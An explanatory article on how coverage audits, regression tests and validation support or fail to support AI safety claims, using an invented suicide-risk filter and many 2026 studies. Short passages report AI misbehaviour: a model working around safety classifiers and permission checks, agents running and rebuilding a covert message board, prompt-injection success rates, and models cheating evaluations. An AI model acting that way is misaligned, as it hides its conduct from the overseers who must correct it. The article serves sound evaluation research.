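# Coverage audits, regression tests and validation as evidence for AI safety claims

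## What is the difference between a coverage audit, a regression test and validation?

An AI safety claim is a statement that a particular AI system is acceptably safe, or safer than another, in some respect and under some conditions. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make such claims when they release a new model, and companies that sell safety products make them in their advertising. The evidence is usually a test in which someone gave the system a set of inputs and judged its outputs.

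A coverage audit compares a set of tests with a list of hazards, requirements or claims to show what the developer tested. A regression test reruns a fixed set of tests after a change to the system to find out whether its behaviour got worse. Validation is evidence that a test result supports the way people interpret and use it. These three kinds of evidence are easy to confuse, and a developer can describe a system as "tested" while having a lot of one kind and none of another.

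The US standards agency NIST describes consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that the useful question is which claims a given evaluation establishes, and rejects some critics' conclusion that safety tests are close to worthless.

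### Items, suites and graders

A test item is one input with a rule for scoring the response, and a test suite is a collection of such items. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the item a "task" and each attempt at it a "trial". Developers run several trials per item because a language model's output varies from run to run. In the guide's example, a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts will pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

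The grader is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a failure. Some graders are simple code that looks for an exact match, some are language models with written instructions, and some are human experts. Safety testing has no answer key for what counts as "harmful", so a safety score depends heavily on the grader as well as the model. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* describes an experiment in which three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to synthetic mental-health prompts. They often disagreed, most of all when the user was suicidal or in danger of self-harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), a crossed evaluation of five safety benchmarks (published test suites), found that the choice of scoring method changed the results more than the choice of prompts did.

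### An invented example: the suicide-risk filter

This example, including its figures, is invented. A company sells a filter that flags chat messages from people at risk of suicide and advertises it as "100% detection, clinically validated".

The company keeps a list of 20 kinds of at-risk message and has test items for 17 of them. Its test suite has 500 at-risk messages, covering 50 scenarios in 10 wordings each. Both the old and new versions of the filter caught all 500. In a later field study, clinicians judged 10,000 real conversations, each with a different person, and found 100 people at risk. The filter flagged 80 of those 100 people and 495 of the other 9,900.

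All of this can be true at once. The list of 20 kinds is relevant to the word "detection" because it shows which kinds of message the company looked for. The two runs of the suite show that "100%" is correct for those 500 messages, both before and after the update. The field study is relevant to "clinically validated" and to whether the 100% figure holds for real people.

### What each kind of evidence consists of

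Software engineers know the coverage audit as requirements traceability. *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017), a vocabulary from three standards bodies, defines this as a discernible link between each requirement and the code and checks that belong to it. Engineers can keep these links in a table, where a row without a check is a gap. The filter company's table has three such rows. The audit doesn't measure how well the filter performed, so the company would still have covered 17 of the 20 kinds if the filter had missed every message.

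For AI systems, making the list is the hard part, because nobody has a complete inventory of the ways a chatbot can do harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) offers a checklist under which benchmark makers state the risks they evaluate, document the ones they exclude, and acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee safety against untested risks. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) recommends that they also declare the languages, jurisdictions and deployment contexts, because nobody can judge whether the exclusions matter without them. If all 500 of the filter company's messages were in English, a list that sorts messages only by kind would not show it.

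The standard definition of a regression test is "retesting to detect faults introduced by modification". ISO/IEC/IEEE separate this from confirmation testing, in which engineers rerun failed tests to check whether a repair worked. A regression test checks whether the repair broke anything else. Anthropic frames the question as "Does the agent still handle all the tasks it used to?" and expects a pass rate of nearly 100%. Anthropic also says that once a system has learned to pass a set of difficult items, the set can "graduate" into the regression suite. A score near 100% is therefore partly a result of selecting items the system could already pass. Such a score is expected when nothing has broken, so it is a poor basis for advertising the system.

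Another weakness of the filter's suite is that every message in it comes from a person at risk. A filter that flagged every message would also catch 500 of 500. If the new version had started to flag thousands of ordinary conversations, the regression test would have shown no change. For much the same reason, Anthropic's guide advises developers to include cases where the behaviour should not occur.

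Validation involves checking whether a measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) proposes two questions from her training as a biochemist: what did the experiment measure, and what claims does that support? In her laboratory example, cells contain less of a protein after a treatment. This does not show that the treatment suppresses production of the protein, because the cells may instead be breaking it down faster. In her AI example, a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but this does not show that it can help somebody rescue a failed experiment.

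A validation study tries to close such a gap by comparing the test result with some better judgement of the truth. In 2026 Bentley, of the mental-health company Spring Health, and co-authors checked VERA-MH, an automated test of how safely chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, against human judgement. The invented field study compares the filter's results with the clinicians' verdicts. A customer who reads "clinically validated" learns that a study took place, but not whether the result was good. In the filter's case, the result contradicts the "100%" printed beside that phrase.

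*Mental Health AI Safety Claims Must Preserve Temporal Evidence* (Dutta and Kandala, 2026) argues that validation takes more than adding test items. Most tests of mental-health chatbots score isolated responses, final outcomes or the overall quality of a dialogue, but serious failures can build up over a conversation, as when a chatbot repeatedly reinforces a harmful belief or a user slowly becomes dependent on it. The paper regards this mismatch as a source of invalid conclusions as well as a gap in coverage. In the filter example, the company could write items for the three missing kinds of message and reach 20 out of 20, but it still wouldn't know how the filter handles a person whose risk shows only across thirty messages, each harmless when read alone.

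### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish "validation" from "verification", though the two have often been confused. Both are confirmation by objective evidence. In wording that ISO/IEC/IEEE take from earlier standards, verification confirms that "specified requirements have been fulfilled", and validation that "the requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The usual summary is that verification shows that the developers built the system right, and validation that they built the right system. SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*, from a reference work for systems engineers, includes a definition that places the system "in the intended operational environment". Verification can happen much further from the user, since the evidence may come from an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents, according to Electropedia's *verification*.

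Suppose the filter's written specification is "flag every message in the suite". The company has then verified its product completely, yet the product missed people in the field. Under the standard, a verified system may still be unsuitable for its actual users. Regression testing is a form of verification because it checks that a changed system still meets its specified requirements.

The standard vocabulary does not clearly distinguish "validation" from "verification". One of its five definitions of "validation" is an evaluation of whether a system "satisfies specified requirements", which is verification. A seller who has checked a product against its own specification can therefore call it "validated" and cite an international standard. The word is informative only if the seller also states what the product was compared with and for which use, and a new use requires a new validation.

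Medicine has defined these terms more precisely. Goldsack, Coravos and colleagues (2020), in *Verification, analytical validation, and clinical validation (V3)*, set out three stages for evaluating wearable sensors and their software. For a step counter, verification means putting the motion sensor on a shaking bench with a known acceleration and checking the raw signal. Analytical validation checks the algorithm that turns the signal into a measure, such as a step count. Clinical validation checks that the measure acceptably identifies or predicts a patient's condition or experience, in a defined population and context of use, and researchers generally do this with patients with and without the condition. Under these definitions, the 500-message suite could never justify the word "clinically", because it contains no patients and no cases without risk. The field study has roughly the right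 design for clinical validation. Whether the filter improves anyone's outcomes is a separate question, which Goldsack and colleagues call clinical utility.

Engineers validate a system for a use, while measurement specialists validate an interpretation of a test score. These are the same task for the filter, because the filter is itself a test whose result, a flag, is interpreted as "this person is at risk". For a chatbot they are separate tasks, so a developer has to check both whether the chatbot suits its users and whether the safety score is a guide to that. NIST (2026) notes that its AI risk management framework calls for testing, evaluation, verification and validation together.

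### The parts of a complete safety claim

The same ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines a claim more strictly than everyday speech does. A claim is a true-or-false statement that sets limits on both the value of an unambiguously defined property and the uncertainty about that value, for a stated period and under stated conditions. It usually concerns specified versions of a product. Applied to AI safety, this definition gives a claim five parts, and the filter's advertisement lacks most of them.

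| Part of the claim | What the reader needs to know | "100% detection, clinically validated" |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which product, which release, with which safeguards switched on | Missing |
| Hazard | Which harm or failure the claim concerns | "Detection", without an object |
| Conditions of use | Which users, languages and settings | Missing |
| Failure rate or comparison | How often it fails, or what it is safer than | "100%", without a statement of what was counted |
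| Remaining uncertainty | How far off the figure may be, and how long the claim holds | Missing |

Fuller claims appear in system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with a new model to set out their tests and safety conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, covers two configurations of one model, of which Fable has the stricter safeguards. It identifies the configuration used in each evaluation and discloses that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. It claims that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests slightly worse than Anthropic's other recent models when the whole request came in a single message. That claim specifies a system, a hazard, a condition and a comparison. The card also reports that the model worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions that Anthropic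 monitored during internal use, which gives both a rate and its denominator.

The same document includes a brief example of reasoning about validation. In a test of political influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated people, which left it unclear what the score meant for human targets.

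Risk reports make broader claims about a company's systems as a whole. Anthropic's report of February 2026, the first under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (the company's rules for handling catastrophic risk), evaluates how much catastrophic risk its models pose, given their capabilities and the measures in place to reduce that risk. Evidence from outside the test suite can change these judgements. In the September system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) as "low rather than very low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

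The claims on product pages are the shortest, and their wording can have legal consequences. Goldsack and colleagues explain that US regulators evaluate what a manufacturer claims about a health product rather than what the product can do, so changing only the description can turn an unregulated product into a regulated medical device.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Ash is the closest real counterpart to the invented filter. The researchers ran it on four published test sets and then examined 20,000 real conversations. On the test sets' suicide and self-harm prompts, its failure rates ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. In the real conversations, the reviewing clinicians found no case of suicide risk that went without crisis resources, but three mentions of self-harm did.

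The test sets covered only the conversational model, without the separate classifier that monitors live conversations, so the test and real-world figures describe different systems. The clinicians read only conversations that a language-model grader had flagged and the classifier had not. They never saw failures that the grader did not flag, so Stamatis and colleagues present their real-world failure rate as a lower bound.

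## What does a coverage audit show?

A coverage audit can show whether a test suite has any items on a given hazard. The result depends on which hazards the auditor chose to list. The audit does not show whether that list is complete or how well the system behaves when it meets a hazard.

### The steps of an audit

The auditor starts by choosing a list, such as the suicide-risk filter's 20 kinds of at-risk message, the requirements of a regulation, or the claims a developer has published about its own product. The audit cannot show whether a hazard missing from the list is covered.

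The auditor then maps each test item to the entries it exercises, which takes judgement. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) had three researchers consider pairs of published safety claims and test prompts. They kept a pair when at least two researchers thought the model's response would be evidence about the claim, and not just related to the same topic. The researchers' agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a second team with the same claims and prompts would probably report somewhat different coverage.

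The auditor also has to decide how many items an entry needs before it counts as covered. Moshood and colleagues required one, the most lenient rule possible. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a paper from an AI auditing firm, illustrates how much one item can miss. It cites published results on whether GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, would disclose an email address that someone had entered into its conversation. The model disclosed the address in 0% of attempts without examples, 51% of attempts with one example of a model disclosing an address, and 84% of attempts with three. An auditor whose suite held only attempts without examples would have marked "leaks of personal data" as covered, with no failures. The number of items also limits what a result with no failures can show about the failure rate.

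When reporting gaps, the auditor needs to separate untested entries from entries where the tests found no failure. Moshood and colleagues label untested entries "not covered" and the others "no counterexample observed". The Eticas taxonomy leaves a visible empty slot for leaks of personal data from one customer to another, because the firm has no test for them yet. The auditor should also confirm that the mapped items ran. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a release gate, the automated check that decides whether software can ship, that passed on the basis of checks it never ran.

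### How the list changes the percentage

The filter company tests 17 of 20 kinds of message, so it can report 85% coverage. It can also report quite different figures from the same test messages.

| How the company counts | Covered | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| The original 20 kinds | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| The three untested kinds merged into one | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Each untested kind split into four | 17 of 29 | 59% |
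| At least three scenarios required for each kind | At most 16 of 20 | At most 80% |
| Kinds weighted by their share of real at-risk cases | Kinds that make up 70% of cases | 70% |

The 94% and the 59% differ only in how finely the company divides the kinds it did not test. The 80% follows from the size of the suite. If every scenario belongs to a single kind, covering 17 kinds with three scenarios each takes 51 scenarios, and the suite has 50. The 70% assumes that the three untested kinds make up 30% of real cases. This figure is probably the most useful one for a customer, but the company needs a sample of real conversations to calculate it.

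None of these figures is a detection rate. Suppose 30 of the 100 at-risk people in the field study wrote messages of kinds the suite didn't test. The filter flagged 80 of the 100, so at least 10 of the people it flagged wrote such messages. It may also have missed people who wrote messages of kinds the suite did test.

Auditors of general-purpose AI can choose from many lists of risks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues report at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk, and their own has 70 active subcategories. AIR 2024, drawn from regulations and company policies, has 314 types of risk, and the MIT AI Risk Repository has more than 1,700 risks. A suite with items for 60 hazards could cover most of the shortest of these lists but less than 4% of the longest. Readers therefore cannot interpret a coverage percentage unless the auditor publishes the list with it.

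### Auditing a developer's published claims

Moshood and colleagues took their list of safety claims from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, covering mental health and self-harm, harmful and violent content, and fairness and bias. Software extracted 178 candidate statements, and the researchers accepted 56 as safety claims. They judged that 29 of these could be tested by sending prompts to the model. Most of the other 27 concerned internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders cannot repeat. The test items were 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that models ought to refuse. Only 17 of the 29 testable claims had any relevant prompts.

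That is 59% of the testable claims, but only 30% of all 56 claims. The prompts covered 9 of the 11 claims (82%) that a model would contradict by complying with a harmful request. All three percentages correctly describe the same audit. The total of 56 may be too low, because the software found only 10 of the 15 relevant sections in the two system cards.

After the coverage audit, the researchers tested whether the models behaved as the covered claims described. Both models refused more than 95% of the original prompts. The researchers then generated 1,836 reworded versions, for example by adding the word "quietly" to a request for ways to filter out job applicants by gender. Three automated graders, voting by majority, found 312 cases in which a model refused the original prompt but complied with a reworded one. Human reviewers confirmed only 19 of these, so relying on the automated graders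 alone would have overstated the number of failures about sixteenfold. In 159 of the rejected cases, the rewording had removed the harmful intent, and in most of the others the model had not clearly complied.

The 19 genuine failures still contradicted 6 of the 9 covered claims about refusal, which is good evidence that a claim can be both covered and false. How much a failure undermines a claim depends on the claim's wording, since one failure refutes the claim that a model always refuses but not the claim that it usually does. It also depends on how prompts are mapped to claims. One of the six claims comes from a sentence in Anthropic's system card about results on BBQ, a question-answering test of social bias. The sentence ends with the statement that the model "does not produce unfair or stereotyped outputs", and the researchers counted a response that listed ethnic slurs as a counterexample.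 Someone who reads the sentence as a statement about BBQ alone would not have mapped the prompt for that response to it.

### Auditing public benchmarks against the EU Code of Practice

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger audit. It compares six benchmarks with 13 capabilities and 9 propensities (behavioural tendencies) from the EU's Code of Practice, which accompanies the AI Act and lists what developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should evaluate. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each of 194,955 questions from the benchmarks with the capabilities and propensities it tests.

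More than 100,000 questions concerned the tendency to present false information as fact (hallucination), and about 56,000 concerned discriminatory bias. Only 31 concerned offensive cyber capabilities, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 concerned autonomy. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, replicate or improve itself, or automate AI research, all central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system.

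Some of the large counts overstate how much is tested, as Prandi and colleagues explain. The classifier labelled 9,502 questions as tests of processing several media, such as images and sound, but most were text questions that only mention something visual, like a diagram in a geometry problem. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, because the classifier treated a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. The questions on misalignment with human values mostly test knowledge of ethical theories. An entry can have hundreds or thousands of items that don't usefully test it, so an audit needs separate evidence that the items measure the named hazard.

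The zeros depend on how accurately the classifier labelled questions. It agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, but it missed about a quarter of the experts' capability labels. Prandi and colleagues argue, plausibly, that gaps this large would remain even with considerable classification error. However, the sample probably contained no questions on evading oversight, in which case it could not show whether the classifier would recognise one.

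The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. Four of the six test general knowledge or reasoning, so we would not expect them to include questions about self-replication. Prandi and colleagues chose mainly benchmarks that large developers cite in public, because they wanted to compare the Code with the evidence that developers publish. They acknowledge that companies also use more specialised and often confidential evaluations. Even so, they conclude that the field lacks "any standardized method" to detect the three capabilities, which six benchmarks cannot show.

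A later survey found tests of this kind. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 safety benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as web browsers. Six deal mainly with autonomy and control. One of them, RepliBench, has 86 tasks on self-replication, and another, SHADE-Arena, tests covert sabotage under monitoring. All six date from 2025 or 2026, so some may have appeared too late for *Bench-2-CoP* to include.

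Li and colleagues also warn that coverage counts overstate how deeply benchmarks test a risk. Seven benchmarks in their catalogue cover risks to an agent's memory, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when software summarises a long conversation to save space. They ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Either benchmark would be enough to mark prompt injection as covered, but the attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 100% of the time on AgentDojo and 0% of the time on InjecAgent.

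### Does code coverage predict fault finding?

Software engineers have studied the value of coverage for longer. Their usual measure is code coverage, which uses the program itself as the list of things to test. Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that run during the tests, and branch coverage is the share of the possible outcomes of its decisions that occur. Suppose a program shortens any message over 2,000 characters. One long message runs every statement, but full branch coverage also requires a short message, which the program leaves unchanged. Tools can record both measures automatically, so nobody has to judge which test covers which item.

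A test suite cannot find faults in code it never runs, so low coverage is a warning. High coverage is harder to interpret, because a test can run a line without checking that the result is right.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, compared the coverage of 31,000 test suites for five Java systems with the share of artificial faults each suite detected. Coverage had a moderate to high correlation with fault finding when they ignored the size of the suites, but only a low to moderate one when they controlled for size. A 2021 post with the same title on the research blog It Will Never Work in Theory concludes that the number of tests has most of the predictive value. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised against using coverage as a quality target, according to *Silent Success*. The artificial faults they used seem to be a reasonable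 stand-in for real ones, since Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, found a correlation between detecting artificial faults and detecting 357 real ones, independently of coverage.

Other researchers have disputed this. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016) describes earlier experiments in which Wong and colleagues found that coverage tracked fault finding more closely than suite size did, and Namin and Andrews found that both mattered. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes himself, argued in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* that suite size is not a confounding variable. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests, so a comparison at a fixed size may remove part of the benefit it is meant to measure. There may also be a threshold, as *On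 the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) cites work by Chekam and colleagues in which fault detection rose significantly only once coverage was high.

In the most recent reply, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models saw the corrected code, those whose tests had higher branch coverage also caught more of the real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 across 13 model settings. Among suites from the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2.

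When the models were given the buggy code instead, coverage was a poor guide in every comparison. The models often treated the bug as intended behaviour and wrote tests that required it. In one case, a faulty function reported that two identical texts were different because they were stored in different formats, and a model wrote a test that required this result. Coverage was therefore informative for regression testing, provided that the starting version is sound. A developer making a safety claim about a new model usually cannot assume a sound starting version, because the model may already have faults.

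Code coverage is of little use for a language model, which runs nearly all of its program code on every prompt. The closest parallel to a list of hazards is a program's written description. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) measures how much of such a description the tests exercise. Higher coverage was associated with better fault detection, even among suites of the same size. In suites of three tests, the chance of detecting a fault was 7 to 9 percentage points higher with full coverage than with none. This modest gain vanished in larger suites. None of these experiments tested whether suites that cover more hazards find more of a chatbot's harmful failures.

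### Using gaps to choose the next tests

The case for coverage is stronger when it is used to decide what to test next. Yoav Hollander, who helped create a method called coverage-driven verification, has spent decades verifying chips and self-driving vehicles. On the blog of Foretellix, which makes verification tools for such vehicles, he argues that AI developers should borrow the method. He describes this as reasoning by analogy and reports no results from language models.

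Engineers first choose a few ways in which situations can vary, called dimensions. For a vehicle, these include the weather, the type of road and the behaviour of other road users. Hollander's example for an AI model has six, among them the role the model is playing and the kind of temptation it faces. If each dimension had five possible values, there would be 15,625 combinations. Engineers don't try to test them all. They might combine the values of two dimensions at a time, which gives 375 pairs, and vary everything else at random. For each pair, called a "bucket", they record how often the tests exercised it, relative to the plan, and how often the system failed.

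In Hollander's illustration, a model that acts as a chief executive and is tempted by profit fails 0.5% of the time, but the tests have reached only 23% of the planned coverage. A model that acts as an AI researcher and is tempted by reputation fails 5.2% of the time, at 95% of the planned coverage. The chief executive case looks safer and mainly needs more tests, while the researcher case needs a repair. A single coverage figure or failure rate would hide this difference. Coverage doesn't have to predict fault finding very well for this purpose, because it isn't being used to measure quality.

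The engineers revise the list as they learn. Hollander's example in Foretellix's *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* is a covert message board that OpenAI's agents ran inside an internal software repository from early May 2026. OpenAI wiped the repository in July without knowing about the board, and the agents rebuilt the board within days. Hollander suggests that a developer should fix the particular fault and also add a dimension for the ways agents can communicate. He also observes that the board went unnoticed because there was no check that would have found it. A suite can put a system in the right situation and still have no grader that looks for the failure, so an audit should cover the checks as well as the situations.

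Hollander accepts that the method is weaker against adversaries. Failure rates are no longer meaningful when an attacker can find the worst case and use it every time, and 95% coverage gives little assurance if the attack lies in the other 5%. He expects the same problem with an already misaligned model that cheats during its evaluations.

### Hazards that are on no list

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* sorted 210 safety benchmarks by how well researchers had identified and understood the risk in advance. Of these, 170 (81%) test only predefined, known risks, for example with a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Another 33 search for new examples of an anticipated risk, often by automatically generating variations on prompts. Five test problems that are well known elsewhere in machine learning but rarely appear in safety tests, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data.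 Only two look for unforeseen risks. Just 72 of the 210 specify which risks they leave out, so an auditor often cannot tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight.

An auditor who used these benchmarks as the list would miss the same cases the benchmarks miss, and better auditing software would not help. *Silent Success* surveyed tools that evaluate a claim against a given set of cases and found none that establishes whether those are the cases the claim is about.

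The filter company has the same problem with its list. A clinician could prove the list incomplete by finding one at-risk person whose messages fit none of the 20 kinds, but couldn't prove it complete, however many people they found whose messages did fit.

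## What does a regression test show?

A regression test can show which items a new version of a system fails that the old version passed, and how much the overall failure rate may have changed. It only compares the two versions, so it can find no regression even if both are unsafe.

### How the comparison works

The developer first freezes the test suite by keeping the items, the grader, the model's settings and the software that runs the tests the same. A change to any of these can look like a change in the model. In a side experiment in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule that extracts the final answer from a model's text. The model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%, although its text was identical.

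The developer then runs both versions on every item and sorts the items into four groups. This invented example has 1,000 items:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 940 still passing | 10 newly failing |
| Old version failed | 12 newly passing | 38 still failing |

The old version failed 50 items and the new version fails 48, so the failure rate has fallen by 0.2 percentage points. The new version fixed twelve items but fails ten that the old one passed, and the total doesn't show which. If those ten concern suicide and the twelve concern swearing, the new version is probably more dangerous. The developer needs to read the newly failing items as well as count them.

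Researchers call a newly failing item a negative flip. The negative flip rate is the share of items passed by the old version that the new version fails, so here it is 10 of 950, or about 1.1%. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied these flips in six real updates of open models. For example, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict flips from measures such as the model's confidence in its answer. No measure worked best for every task and update, so a developer can't rely on any single one to choose which items to check.

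Companies that build products on another company's model need to run regression tests even when their own code hasn't changed. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) treats instability after changes as a separate category of risk. A new model from the provider, an edited prompt or an updated collection of documents can change how a product behaves without any visible change to its code.

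### Separating real changes from noise

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an item may flip even when nothing has changed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same model twice with identical settings on about 25,000 benchmark items. The verdict flipped on 1.3% of them, because small rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can add up to a different answer. Changes that should make no difference in theory, such as different hardware, flipped up to 2.8%. The 22 flips in the invented example are 2.2% of its items, so they could all be noise. The developer can check this by running the old version twice and counting the flips.

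The safety verdict on a model's response to a prompt can change from run to run. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, running each prompt 20 times per model with different random seeds and temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts received more than one verdict (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word, 5% to 12% of the prompts did. Some of that variation came from the grader, which was also a language model.

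The solution is to run each item several times with each version and compare the pass rates. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, did this with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error would explain. Cacioli ran 2,000 exam questions ten times each on Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but this was the net result of 306 questions that reliably improved and 254 that reliably got worse. Among these questions, the median change was nine correct answers out of ten. Qwen 3 did better in economics, physics and psychology but worse in law, a difference that the overall accuracy does not show.

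Cacioli also checked how well a single run would have detected changes after an update of Meta's Llama 3. The single run missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes (42%). Of the 329 changes it flagged, 83 (25%) were noise.

Larsen recommends running a test once at temperature zero, three times at low temperatures and more at higher ones. The goal is to find the verdict a model gives most often, which can be the wrong target for safety. Suppose a model gives a harmful response in one run out of ten before an update and four out of ten after it. The model passes by majority vote both times, but users would get harmful responses four times as often after the update.

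### Why "no regression" needs a margin

Even if all 22 flips in the invented example are real, the 1,000 items are only a sample of the inputs the developer cares about. Another 1,000 would have given a somewhat different result. If *b* items newly fail and *c* newly pass out of *N*, the change in the failure rate is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, and its standard error is:

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*N*) / *N*

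In the example, the standard error is √22/1,000, or about 0.47 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from a failure rate about 1.1 points lower to one 0.7 points higher. The test result is therefore compatible with either a modest improvement or a modest loss.

The formula accounts for both versions being tested on the same items. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give an interval about twice as wide. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. If the ten newly failing items are ten wordings of one scenario, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

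"No regression" is a claim that two versions are nearly equal. No finite test can show that they are exactly equal, so the developer has to state how large a loss would be acceptable. Medical researchers face the same problem when they try to show non-inferiority, meaning that a new drug is not meaningfully worse than an existing one. They set a margin, the largest loss they would tolerate. The European Medicines Agency expects the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference between the drugs to lie on the right side of this margin. It requires a clinical and a statistical justification for the margin, and says that no single rule can cover every situation. Its draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence also covers comparisons of risk profiles, which is closer to what an AI safety claim needs.

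The invented update passes with a margin of one point, because the interval ends at 0.7, but fails with a margin of half a point. If the versions are truly equal and items flip at the same rate, the developer would need about 6,900 items to have an 80% chance of passing at half a point. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed, so developers have a reason to choose a generous margin. It therefore matters whether they chose it before seeing the results.

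A reasonable margin depends on the hazard. One extra failure per hundred might be tolerable for mild rudeness but unacceptable for replies to suicidal users. Small losses can also accumulate. If each of five updates is allowed to be one point worse than the version before it, the fifth could pass every test and still be five points worse than the original. Developers can guard against this by also comparing each new version with a fixed earlier one.

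### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Developers often report that they found no statistically significant difference. Kübler and colleagues propose a significance test that looks only at the items that flipped between passing and failing. If the new version is no worse overall, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Ten new failures out of 22 flips is unremarkable for a fair coin.

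The test is good at finding losses when there are enough items. Kübler and colleagues applied it to compressed models, which store their numbers less precisely so that they are cheaper to run. Two compressed versions of one Llama model flipped similar shares of items, 8.7% and 9.0%. The first showed no overall loss, but the second lost 0.8 points of accuracy, which the test found would very rarely happen by chance.

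The same test can miss a serious loss when the suite has few items. Suppose six items in a 100-item suite newly fail and two newly pass. A fair coin gives at least six heads in eight tosses about 14% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the usual 5% level. But the 95% interval for the change in failure rate runs from roughly 1.5 points lower to 9.5 points higher. The developer could truthfully report "no significant regression" even if the failure rate had risen by several points. A smaller suite makes that report easier to obtain but makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass.

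Singh shows that comparisons often find no significant difference between two models without establishing that they are equivalent. He collected published item-by-item results for compressed models and their originals. In the newer of his two collections, 17% of 309 comparisons could establish equivalence to within two points, 6% showed a significant difference, and nearly 78% could do neither.

### An audit of equivalence claims

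Singh also audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs about as well as its original. He took them from research papers, model cards (the documentation published with a model) and vendors' websites. None had a margin stated in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a number measured afterwards, such as the percentage of the original's accuracy that the compressed model retained. None had public item-by-item results for the tasks it covered, so outsiders could not count the flips.

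Five of the claims gave too little information to assess numerically. For the other 11, Singh supplied a margin of two points and estimated how many items each evaluation needed. Ten had enough, and whether the eleventh did depended on the assumed flip rate. The main fault was therefore that the claims lacked a stated standard, and Singh does not call any of them false. His item counts may be slightly too low. They give an 80% chance of supporting the claim that a compressed model is not worse by more than two points, but the usual formula for equivalence in both directions requires almost 40% more items.

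These evaluations measured accuracy, and 16 claims are too few to estimate how common the fault is elsewhere. The audit is still relevant to safety because a company that tests a full model and then sells a compressed one relies on the same kind of claim.

### Changes that the total hides

In Singh's full collection of 1,707 comparisons, the median share of items that flipped was about five times the median change in accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they got different items right.

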